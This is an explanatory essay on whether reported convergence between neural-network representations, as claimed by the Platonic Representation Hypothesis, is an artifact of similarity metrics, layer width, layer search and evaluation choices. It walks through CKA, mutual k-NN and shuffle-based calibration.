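# Are measured convergence results between neural networks artifacts of similarity metrics and evaluation choices?

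## The convergence claim and how it is measured

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. The activations that a network or layer produces for a set of inputs are its *representation* of those inputs. Researchers have compared the representations of separately trained networks since the mid-2010s. Many report that these representations are similar, that the similarity is greater among stronger networks, and that it extends to networks trained on different *modalities*, kinds of data such as images, text, video or audio.

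Most reports of convergence rest on a similarity score, a single number computed from two representations. If two large networks score higher than two small ones, the large networks may be more alike. But large networks also have wider layers and more of them, and either difference can raise the score without any added similarity. Researchers disagree about which explains the higher scores. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) treats convergence as established, while *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence for it across modalities "substantially weaker than subsequent work suggests".

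The hypothesis in Trask's title comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (PRH) by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different tasks are converging on a common representation, which they call "a shared statistical model of reality". The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and the networks recover the world that cast them.

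The paper defines "statistical model of reality" fairly exactly for an idealized world, a sequence of discrete events that each modality records one-to-one, without losing information. In that world, a contrastive learner, which is trained to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random, learns a representation in which the similarity of two inputs equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. One-to-one recording doesn't change these frequencies, so a learner trained on images and one trained on text arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues say the argument holds strictly only when no information is lost, and captions leave out much of what is in an image.

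Huh and colleagues also measure similarities between inputs. Comparing raw activations would be no use, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, and the two layers may have different numbers of neurons. They instead describe each representation *f* by its *kernel*, the table of inner products K(x, x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ for all pairs of inputs. On their project page, they count two representations as the same if their kernels match on corresponding inputs. Neuroscientists had already faced this problem when comparing brains. *Representational geometry*, a neuroscience review, recommends comparing tables of dissimilarities because this avoids having to match locations in one brain to locations in another. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described the approach as "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models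 Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

### The steps of a measurement

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, list five components that researchers control in nearly all such studies: the data, the systems, the measurements taken from them, the embeddings derived from those measurements, and the function that produces the score. A study of convergence also has to choose among many layers and draw a trend. Put in order, the work looks like this:

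1. **Choose the models.** The researcher decides which families, sizes and training methods to include. If the better models in the pool are also the wider and deeper ones, the final plot cannot separate quality from size.
2. **Choose a probe set**, the inputs that both models will process. Two vision models can look at the same photographs. A vision model and a language model need pairs, usually an image and its caption. The choices are where the inputs come from, how many there are, and how much each caption says about its image.
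3. **Extract layers.** A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the researcher has to reduce these to one vector per caption, for instance by averaging them or by keeping only the last. Rescaling vectors and clipping extreme values also belong here.
4. **Apply a metric**, with whatever settings it has.
5. **Pick a layer pair.** A model with 24 layers and a model with 32 give 768 scores. The researcher can report the highest, an average, or the score at a layer fixed in advance.
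6. **Plot the score against model size or ability.** This requires a yardstick for ability, and a decision on whether to plot raw scores or scores corrected for chance.

### The metrics

Let K and L be the two models' kernels on the same *n* probe inputs. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, first centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero. The score is then

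CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

with each sum running over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*. Read each table as one long vector and this is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the centred tables are proportional.

RSA (representational similarity analysis) comes from neuroscience and compares models by how dissimilar their representations of different inputs are. For n inputs, each model gives a list of n(n−1)/2 distances, one for each pair of inputs, and RSA correlates the two models' lists. The researcher chooses the distance measure and the type of correlation; *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, leaves both unspecified in its definition of RSA. RSA is closely related to CKA, and an extra centring step makes the two equivalent, according to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025).

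Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one model's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the probe set, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations can serve as the score. A variant, SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), first discards the directions in which activations hardly vary, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, on the grounds that most of the rest is noise.

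All of these are *global* metrics: every input counts, however far it lies from the others. Mutual k-NN (mutual k-nearest neighbours) is *local*. For each input *i*, take the set N(i) of its *k* nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many the two sets have in common:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A small case shows the arithmetic. Take six captioned pictures, and suppose that each network simply places them along a line. The image network goes by looks and puts the wolf at 0, the husky at 1, the cat at 3.5, the tiger at 5, the taxi at 10 and the bus at 11. The language network keeps pets together: husky 0, cat 1, wolf 3, tiger 4.5, taxi 10, bus 11. With k = 2 the neighbours are:

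| Input | Nearest two, image network | Nearest two, language network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | husky, cat | tiger, cat | 1 |
| husky | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| cat | tiger, husky | husky, wolf | 1 |
| tiger | cat, husky | wolf, cat | 1 |
| taxi | bus, tiger | bus, tiger | 2 |
| bus | taxi, tiger | taxi, tiger | 2 |

With k = 2, the networks share 9 of 12 neighbours, a score of 0.75. With k = 1, only the taxi and the bus keep their neighbour, and the score drops to 0.33. With k = 5, it is 1, because every input is then a neighbour of every other. On the same positions, RSA (with ordinary Pearson correlation) gives 0.83, linear CKA 0.85 and CCA 0.92. These scores differ only because of the choice of metric and k, since the two networks are the same throughout. The tiger counts as a neighbour of the taxi only because, with just six inputs, there are too few closer ones.

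### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues ran two main comparisons, both using mutual k-NN with k = 10. They preferred this metric after CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

The comparison within vision covered 78 models and 1,000 images from the validation set of Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. Each model's ability was measured by how many of the 19 classification tasks in VTAB, a standard benchmark, it solved. A task counted as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. The models were then grouped by the number of tasks they solved, and the similarity scores were averaged within each group. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. The pool is less varied than its size suggests, because 49 of the 78 models are ResNet-18s, a small and older design, which share one training objective and differ in the images they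 learned from. Another 12 are ResNet-50s, one of them untrained, and 17 are vision transformers, a more modern design.

The comparison between image and language models is the better-known result and is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because the two kinds of model cannot resemble each other merely by picking up the quirks of one dataset. The probe set was 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). The vision models were transformers of several sizes with five kinds of training, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Each image was represented by the vector of the class token, a summary slot in vision transformers, and each caption by the average over its tokens. Feature values above the 95th percentile were clipped, and each vector was scaled to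 length one. Every pair of layers was then scored, and the highest score was kept.

Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher against the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models scored highest, as expected from their training, but their scores fell after fine-tuning on image classification. Language models that scored higher against DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and grade-school mathematics. In a test on a different set of images, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores, which fits the idea that information missing from captions limits how far language and vision models can agree.

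Huh and colleagues report in their appendix that they saw no strong signal of alignment when they represented a caption by its last token instead of the average of its tokens. This doesn't necessarily count against their result, since the last token may be a poor summary of a caption, but it does mean that a choice at step 3 can determine whether a trend appears.

The highest score in the cross-modal comparison was 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Huh and colleagues ask whether 0.16 is strong alignment with the rest of the gap due to noise, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain, and they leave the question open.

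### What "artifact" could mean

Someone who calls this result an artifact could be denying that the score is above chance, that it rises with scale, or that the rise means convergence to one shared representation. Different evidence bears on each claim, and a flaw that undermines one can leave the others unaffected.

The chance level of a metric is the average score that two unrelated representations would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for mutual k-NN it is k/(n−1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, chance is just under 0.01, so the search over layers would have to inflate the score about sixteenfold to explain a result of 0.16. In the six-picture example chance is 0.4, so a score of 0.75 is less than twice chance. Global metrics can have a chance level well above zero, depending on how wide the layers are.

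The claim that similarity rises with scale is about a trend across models, so showing that each score is significantly above chance isn't enough to support it. Every model in a pool could score far above chance without scores rising with size. Scores could also rise with size among models that have nothing in common, if the chance level were higher for larger models. To test the claim, researchers need a chance level that stays constant across models, or they have to correct for it in each model.

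Convergence to one shared representation is a much stronger claim, and no correction for chance can establish it. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but models can share neighbours and still disagree about most distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank the possible criteria of agreement by strength. They place the PRH near the strong end, because it claims agreement on all distances, and its evidence near the weak end, because the data show overlap between neighbour sets. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise treats "convergence" as underspecified unless it is clear what is converging. Rising scores also don't establish how high the scores will go. Scores that climb to 0.16 might continue towards 1, or they might level off at 0.2 because images and captions carry different information.

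*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) proves a conditional version of the strong claim for joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Such networks, trained separately on different modalities, learn the same representation up to a single rotation, provided that the two views in each training pair are observations of the same scene. Ordinary language models, which are the models on the horizontal axis of the cross-modal plot, do not meet that condition because their training pairs are parts of a single document. For them, the theorem only limits how far apart the representations can be.

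## What similarity metrics respond to and whether they track function

Every similarity metric is sensitive to some changes in a representation and unaffected by others, which are called its *invariances*. Mutual k-NN, for instance, depends only on which inputs are nearest to which, so doubling every distance in one model doesn't change the score. The choice of metric therefore determines which differences between networks affect the result.

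CCA has the broadest invariance of the metrics described so far. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear map, meaning any reversible combination of rotation, stretching and shearing. A good argument for this invariance is that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse leaves the network computing the same function.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance makes a metric useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe set has inputs, and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map carries those vectors onto any other such set. A metric that is invariant to these maps must therefore give both sets the same score, whatever the two networks learned. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, as in the cross-modal PRH experiment, a layer reaches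 this width at 1,024 neurons. SVCCA postpones the problem by first discarding low-variance directions.

CKA is invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Kornblith and colleagues argue that uneven stretching should count as a difference because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar directions of largest variance, which a metric like CCA would disregard.

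Muttenthaler and colleagues give an example in which two metrics reasonably disagree. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Linear regression rates them as identical because each contains both signals, but RSA rates them as very dissimilar because distances between inputs depend mostly on A in one system and on B in the other.

### How far CKA can move while behaviour stays the same

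Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA when part of a representation moves. Take a centred representation X, copy it, and choose a subset S containing a fraction ρ of the inputs. Leave S in place and shift all the other points of the copy by a distance *c* in one direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

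ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

The first term depends only on how many points were not moved, and it is tiny when S is small. The second compares the squared length of S's average vector with the average squared length over all inputs, so it is small if the points of S lie in many directions and cancel out in the average. PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the representation's principal components (its directions of greatest variance). It estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses, from 1 to the number of neurons.

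The limit arises because, once the gap is wide enough, the similarities between inputs in the copy depend on little besides which side of the gap each input is on, so CKA is effectively comparing the original with a division into two groups. CKA stays near 1 if the original already consisted of the same two tight groups, and falls otherwise.

In the extreme case, S can be a single outlier, because CKA centres the data and so moving one point away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier whose original squared length was average, the limit is about 1/10,000 × 1 × 5, or 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved relative to one another. The next layer's output may not change at all, if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move.

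Davari and colleagues then tested this on data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and 10,000 from a second cube just beside it, then moved the second cube away. CKA between the original and shifted data soon fell below 0.2, both with a linear kernel and with a Gaussian kernel at its usual settings. They find this counterintuitive, since each cube keeps its internal geometry and the two remain separable. But the drop is more defensible than it looks, because the shift turns what is practically one cloud of points into two. Two random points in a 1,000-dimensional unit cube are about 13 units apart, while the cubes' centres start only 1.1 apart.

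A test on a trained image classifier gives stronger evidence that CKA does not always track function. The test used representations from the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moving one class's representations in a direction that crossed no class boundaries brought CKA towards zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and altered versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only at distances in the thousands.

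CKA can also be unexpectedly high. Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one that had memorized random labels, and one that was untrained. In the early layers, CKA was high between the normally trained network and each of the others, even though their filters looked nothing alike. This is probably because early layers transform the images only slightly, so the representations in all three networks retain the similarities between images already present in the pixels.

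They also tested CKA maps, the tables of CKA scores between every pair of layers in a network, which researchers use to compare architectures. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network to match a chosen map while preserving its outputs. Accuracy went from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. When they lowered similarity measured with a nonlinear kernel, accuracy fell further, to 84.3%. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with raised scores, training had moved a group of images from one class far away from everything else, as in the theorem, although the training objective did not call for this.

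CKA and accuracy can diverge, but here an optimizer was set up to make them diverge, which ordinary training does not aim to do. Davari and colleagues write, "It is not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA", and add that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several metrics, and being particularly cautious when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded ones. Outliers do occur naturally, though. They cite earlier work which found that a few dominant inputs had caused the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks.

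### Testing the metrics against behaviour

If metrics disagree, choosing between them requires a separate criterion. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used the behaviour of the networks. They reasoned that a good metric should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, PWCCA (a weighted form of CCA), and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure of the distance that remains after rotating one representation as close as possible to the other.

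The specificity test compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better on this test, and Procrustes was in between.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a simple classifier on the rest to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the reduced and original representations exceeded the distance between two networks with different random seeds. CKA didn't reach that threshold until 97% of the components were gone, when accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

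Both failures follow from the metrics' invariances. CCA weights all directions equally, even those along which the activations barely vary, so noise in minor directions can swamp the score. In CKA the variances enter squared, so the few largest components dominate.

Ding and colleagues then measured, across many sets of representations, how well each metric's distances predicted differences in behaviour. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 would mean the metric ranked the representations in the same order as the behavioural test.

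| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on unfamiliar sentence types | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds, BERT | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
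| Both training seeds, BERT | Numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image networks | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no score in the last row because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs, which is the case that Kornblith and colleagues' theorem covers.

No metric is best in every row, though Procrustes is always close to the best. The last three rows matter most for claims about convergence because they compare complete networks trained separately with the same recipe. In those rows, the metrics barely predict which networks will perform similarly on unfamiliar inputs. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets for any metric to detect. Even so, a high similarity score between two separately trained models is weak evidence that they will fail on the same inputs.

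Papers that name the same metric may compute it differently. At least three estimators of CKA's numerator are in use, one of them biased, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice can change the score considerably. Some papers report one minus CKA, and others report the arccosine of CKA. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend no single measure, but advise researchers to state the exact implementation and, where possible, to check whether a conclusion holds under several measures.

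### Why the PRH experiments use nearest neighbours

The main plots in the PRH paper use mutual k-NN, so Davari and colleagues' results do not refute them. An outlier changes only its own list of neighbours and the few lists it was on. In the six-picture example of the previous section, suppose the image network moved the bus from position 11 to position 1,000. Linear CKA between the old and new positions would be 0.41, but mutual k-NN with k = 2 would be 0.92, because only the taxi gets a new neighbour.

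Huh and colleagues chose mutual k-NN only after seeing a weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict because it counts every pair of inputs. How similarly a model represents an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much, they say, and two good models could differ on it without either being wrong.

Huh and colleagues also built CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment), a metric that lies between CKA and mutual k-NN. It uses the same sums as CKA but keeps only the pairs of inputs that are among each other's *k* nearest neighbours in both models. It equals CKA when *k* covers the whole probe set and behaves much like mutual k-NN when *k* is small. They computed it between language and vision models for a range of *k*. The trend was inconclusive at high values, but a consistent rise with language ability appeared as *k* fell. The scores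 are plotted relative to the smallest model and divided by their standard deviation, so the plot shows how steady the rise is but not how large.

One interpretation is that the models agree about which inputs are close together but not about which are far apart, and that a local metric is the right tool for detecting this. The steady change with *k* supports this interpretation, because a lucky choice of metric would be more likely to produce a trend at one setting but not at neighbouring ones. Most of the metrics that Huh and colleagues tried also ranked pairs of the 78 vision models in much the same order.

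Huh and colleagues saw a weak result, changed the metric and got a stronger one. With enough metrics, layers and settings to choose from, some combination will show a trend by chance, and Ding and colleagues warned about this freedom in 2021. The agreement among metrics is also less reassuring across modalities, where Huh and colleagues found that the result depended on the metric and on how the vision models had been trained. To their credit, they disclosed all of this, but their choice of metric was still exploratory. Confirming the result would require new models and new data, with the metric fixed beforehand.

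The first reading seems more plausible. But the PRH is a claim that models agree on all distances, including the one between the orange and Bill Gates. If such distances don't matter, the hypothesis has to be narrowed to a claim about neighbourhoods.

### Comparing what representations do

Another approach is to test directly whether one network can use another's representation. In *model stitching*, researchers freeze the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, then train a simple, usually linear, layer to connect them. If the combination performs about as well as B did on its own, the two representations are compatible at that point. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, a similarity metric, can bound the error of a stitched model, so under the theory's assumptions, closely matching kernels imply that stitching will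 work.

The reverse does not hold. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognize handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognize plain patches of colour. They stitched the colour network into the digit network, training and testing the connecting layer on the colour patches. The digit network had scored 99.0% on digits, and the combination scored 100% on colours. They then replaced the colour network with ten random vectors, one per class, adding noise to produce thousands of variants of each, and stitched these in with equal success. They also successfully stitched together a network that recognizes bird songs and one that recognizes photographs.

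The connecting layer evidently needs only a separate cluster for each class, whatever the clusters represent, because it can map each one to a region that the receiving network classifies as some digit. The experiment is deliberately unfair to stitching, because the receiving network ends up doing a task it never trained on. But Smith and colleagues also ran the standard version, in which colour and digit always went together, and a network that relied on colour still passed as compatible with one that relied on shape. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to the fact that standard stitching ignores the two networks' invariances, and proposes a version that takes them into account.

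Murphy and Brostow (2026) run a stricter test in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, using a less flexible map and trying it on concepts that were not used to fit it. For each word, they compute the direction in a model's hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Adding this direction to the activations *steers* the model towards the word. They then look for a single rotation that maps one model's directions onto another's. A rotation cannot stretch or shear, so it can align the two sets of directions only if they already have nearly the same shape.

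They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, across 56 pairings of language models from different families. They checked whether a rotated direction has the right side effects in the receiving model. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Over 2,499 other words, the effects of the rotated direction correlated at 0.72 in late layers with those of the receiving model's own direction. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation's correlation was 92% as high, though this doesn't mean it kept 92% of the steering strength. When they shuffled the word pairs before fitting, the correlation vanished.

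The method also works between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it into a vision–language model and added it to half of a picture showing two dogs. In 92% of such tests, the model reported the new object in that half alone. Because vision–language models are trained on images paired with text, Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers trained without text. Transfer worked both ways for all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, with 84–85% of the effect of the best linear map.

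The transfer between text and these classifiers is modest in absolute terms. The rotated directions had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. They also carried over the general category more than the specific class. About two-thirds of the boost to a class also went to closely related classes, and the intended class came out ahead of all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

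Smith and colleagues' objection applies only partly to these results, because a rotation fitted to random clusters would not carry over to new words. The results also depend less on the metric. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between language models rose with depth under both CKA and mutual k-NN. However, CKA rose with scale only up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off.

Fitting the rotation requires a list of matched words or class names, so the experiment shows only that two models' directions can be aligned once the matches are given. Similar effects on the output can also come from different internal workings. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same list by different procedures.

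The image classifiers never saw text, but language still influenced them somewhat because they learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had named. Murphy and Brostow also tested DINOv2 and its successor, which learn from images without labels. Their agreement with language models was lower than that of networks with randomized layers, and it declined with scale. Huh and colleagues had found that the activations of DINOv2, among other models, aligned more closely with those of better language models.

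## Chance similarity from wide layers and layer search

Gröger and colleagues (ICML 2026) explain how having wider layers, or more of them, raises a model's similarity scores even with models it has nothing in common with. Maria Brbić, whose laboratory in Lausanne did the work, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that they began by asking why a metric should show any similarity between two random models that had never seen data.

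### Why wide layers look alike

Take *n* inputs and two layers with d_x and d_y neurons. The cross-covariance C is a table with a row for each neuron of the first layer and a column for each neuron of the second. Each entry records how strongly two neurons vary together across the inputs. Linear CKA can be written in terms of this table:

CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖Σ_x‖ × ‖Σ_y‖)

Here ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and Σ_x and Σ_y are the corresponding tables within each layer.

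Suppose the two layers are unrelated, and the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated with variance 1. The true covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other is zero, but the sample covariance is almost never exactly zero. The expected square of each entry is 1/(n−1). Squares cannot cancel out, so the expected total over all d_x × d_y entries is d_x d_y/(n−1).

The denominator grows too, but more slowly at first. If both layers have width *d*, each within-layer table has *d* ones on its diagonal and roughly d² noise terms, so ‖Σ‖² is about d + d²/(n−1). Dividing gives

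chance CKA ≈ d / (n − 1 + d)

With 1,024 inputs, as in the cross-modal PRH experiment, this is 0.43 for layers of width 768 and 0.80 for layers of width 4,096.

Wide layers can look similar by chance because, when there are many more neurons than inputs, the vectors of different inputs are nearly at right angles. Each kernel is then large on its diagonal, which holds every input's similarity to itself, and small everywhere else, so any two such kernels look alike. RSA leaves out the diagonal by using only pairs of different inputs, and in Gröger and colleagues' simulations its chance level stayed near zero at every width.

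Width also inflates the scores of models that have some real similarity. Suppose the true CKA, the value that unlimited inputs would give, is 0.25 for both a pair of narrow layers and a pair of wide ones. Under the same assumptions, 1,024 inputs would give about 0.57 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the score tends to 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

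Real layers have lower chance similarity because their neurons are correlated and a few directions carry much of the variance. In the formula, the participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions) roughly replaces *d*. A layer with 4,096 neurons that effectively uses 50 dimensions would have a chance CKA of about 0.05 instead of 0.80. Width still had an effect in trained networks when Gröger and colleagues compared image models that differed only in width, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images. The chance threshold rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

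Debiased CKA, an older remedy, removes the contribution of the diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random tables of between 10 and 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA depended heavily on the number of features, while debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding pure noise to a language model's representations raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version. However, the usual debiased estimator can give arbitrarily low values for perfectly aligned representations if researchers sample both the inputs and the neurons, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This problem mainly affects brain recordings,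 because researchers can read every neuron in a layer of an artificial network.

Mutual k-NN largely escapes the problem, because its chance level of k/(n−1), about 0.01 in the PRH experiment, does not depend on width.

### The luck of the best layer pair

Keeping only the best layer pair raises scores further, because the highest of many random scores is usually higher than the highest of a few, and deeper models offer more pairs. If chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most

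μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant that can be set at 3. The bound holds even though neighbouring layers have similar scores, which in practice makes the search less lucky than M suggests. It also grows slowly: going from 144 pairs (two 12-layer models) to 3,200 (a 40-layer and an 80-layer model) raises the second term by only about a quarter.

How much this matters depends on σ. For mutual k-NN with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, σ is only about 0.001 if the overlaps for different inputs are independent. Even with 768 layer pairs, the bound is then roughly 0.017, far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found. For CKA the two effects add up, because width raises the chance scores that the search starts from. In a demonstration on Gröger and colleagues' project page, with only 128 inputs, unrelated layers reach 0.83, of which 0.67 comes from width and 0.16 from the search.

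### Correcting by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level directly, by repeating the whole measurement on wrongly paired inputs:

1. Score every layer pair and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Score every layer pair again and keep the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
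5. Pool T with the shuffled maxima and find the value *c* at the 95th percentile.
6. Report max((T − c)/(1 − c), 0).

Anything at or below *c* becomes zero, and a perfect score stays at 1. In the example above, with a true CKA of 0.25 and layers of width 4,096, *c* would be about 0.80, and the raw score of 0.85 would become 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The same method brings the narrow layers' score from 0.57 back to 0.25. If the researcher calibrates each layer pair separately and then takes the maximum, the result still rises with depth, so each repetition has to include the search.

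A calibrated score above zero is evidence that the image model's representation of a picture is related to the language model's representation of its caption, but it reveals little about what the two have in common. It might be enough that both represent the subject as a building, particularly because ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs is a coarse test. Shuffling also doesn't remove similarities that two models inherit from shared inputs. Two untrained networks given the same photographs may both preserve which ones have similar pixels, and since shuffling destroys that match, it would count as signal. When Gröger and colleagues fed identical inputs to unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero, but those inputs were random noise, which lacks the groups of similar items found in photographs.

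The method also assumes that all inputs are interchangeable. If the probe set contains clusters, such as several photographs of one event, researchers have to restrict the shuffles to preserve them. On their project page, Gröger and colleagues add that calibration cannot make up for poorly chosen probe data or a biased selection of models.

### What happens to the trends

Gröger and colleagues repeated the cross-modal PRH experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. Layer widths ranged from about 0.2 times to 8 times the number of inputs. The table shows how strongly each metric's scores correlated with the ranking of the language models by ability.

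| Metric | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The global metrics lose most of their trend, while the local ones keep nearly all of it. The main PRH result is almost unchanged because it used mutual k-NN, a local metric. The supporting evidence from CKA and similar metrics, which other papers on cross-modal convergence had also used, no longer holds up.

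The remaining correlation of 0.45 is hard to interpret. The 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, so they are far from independent, and the correlation could reflect a weak trend or none. The row for debiased CKA is more informative. Its average chance level is already about zero, so its correlation of 0.65 must have disappeared because the best shuffled score was higher for the more capable models. That score depends on the spread of chance scores and the number of layers.

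All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and local metrics, and the project page describes the remaining CKA similarity as "a small genuine global signal". However, global similarity does not clearly increase as the models get larger.

The pattern was similar for video. Gröger and colleagues compared the same language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a network trained on video, using 1,024 captioned clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with language ability. Mutual k-NN rose with language ability, but only for the two larger video models, apparently because the smaller ones represented the clips too poorly for a better language model to make a difference.

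In an independent test from astronomy, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025, *The Platonic Universe*) ran eleven families of models on observations of the same galaxies by different instruments, in matched samples of 1,670 to 102,000 galaxies. They measured how well linear predictors could estimate each galaxy's mass, distance (through its redshift) and rate of star formation from the representations. Calibrated mutual k-NN tracked this performance, even when one instrument took pictures and the other recorded spectra, but calibrated CKA did not. The width effect is small with tens of thousands of inputs, so overcorrection alone is unlikely to explain the flat CKA trend. Enlarging a model did not always improve the predictions. For example, enlarging the language part of PaliGemma, a vision–language model, did not help.

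### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships". They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who looked for universals in the relations among particular things. Models increasingly match in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the overall layout. The team contacted the researchers who proposed the PRH before publication, and Brbić told EPFL that their response was "very constructive".

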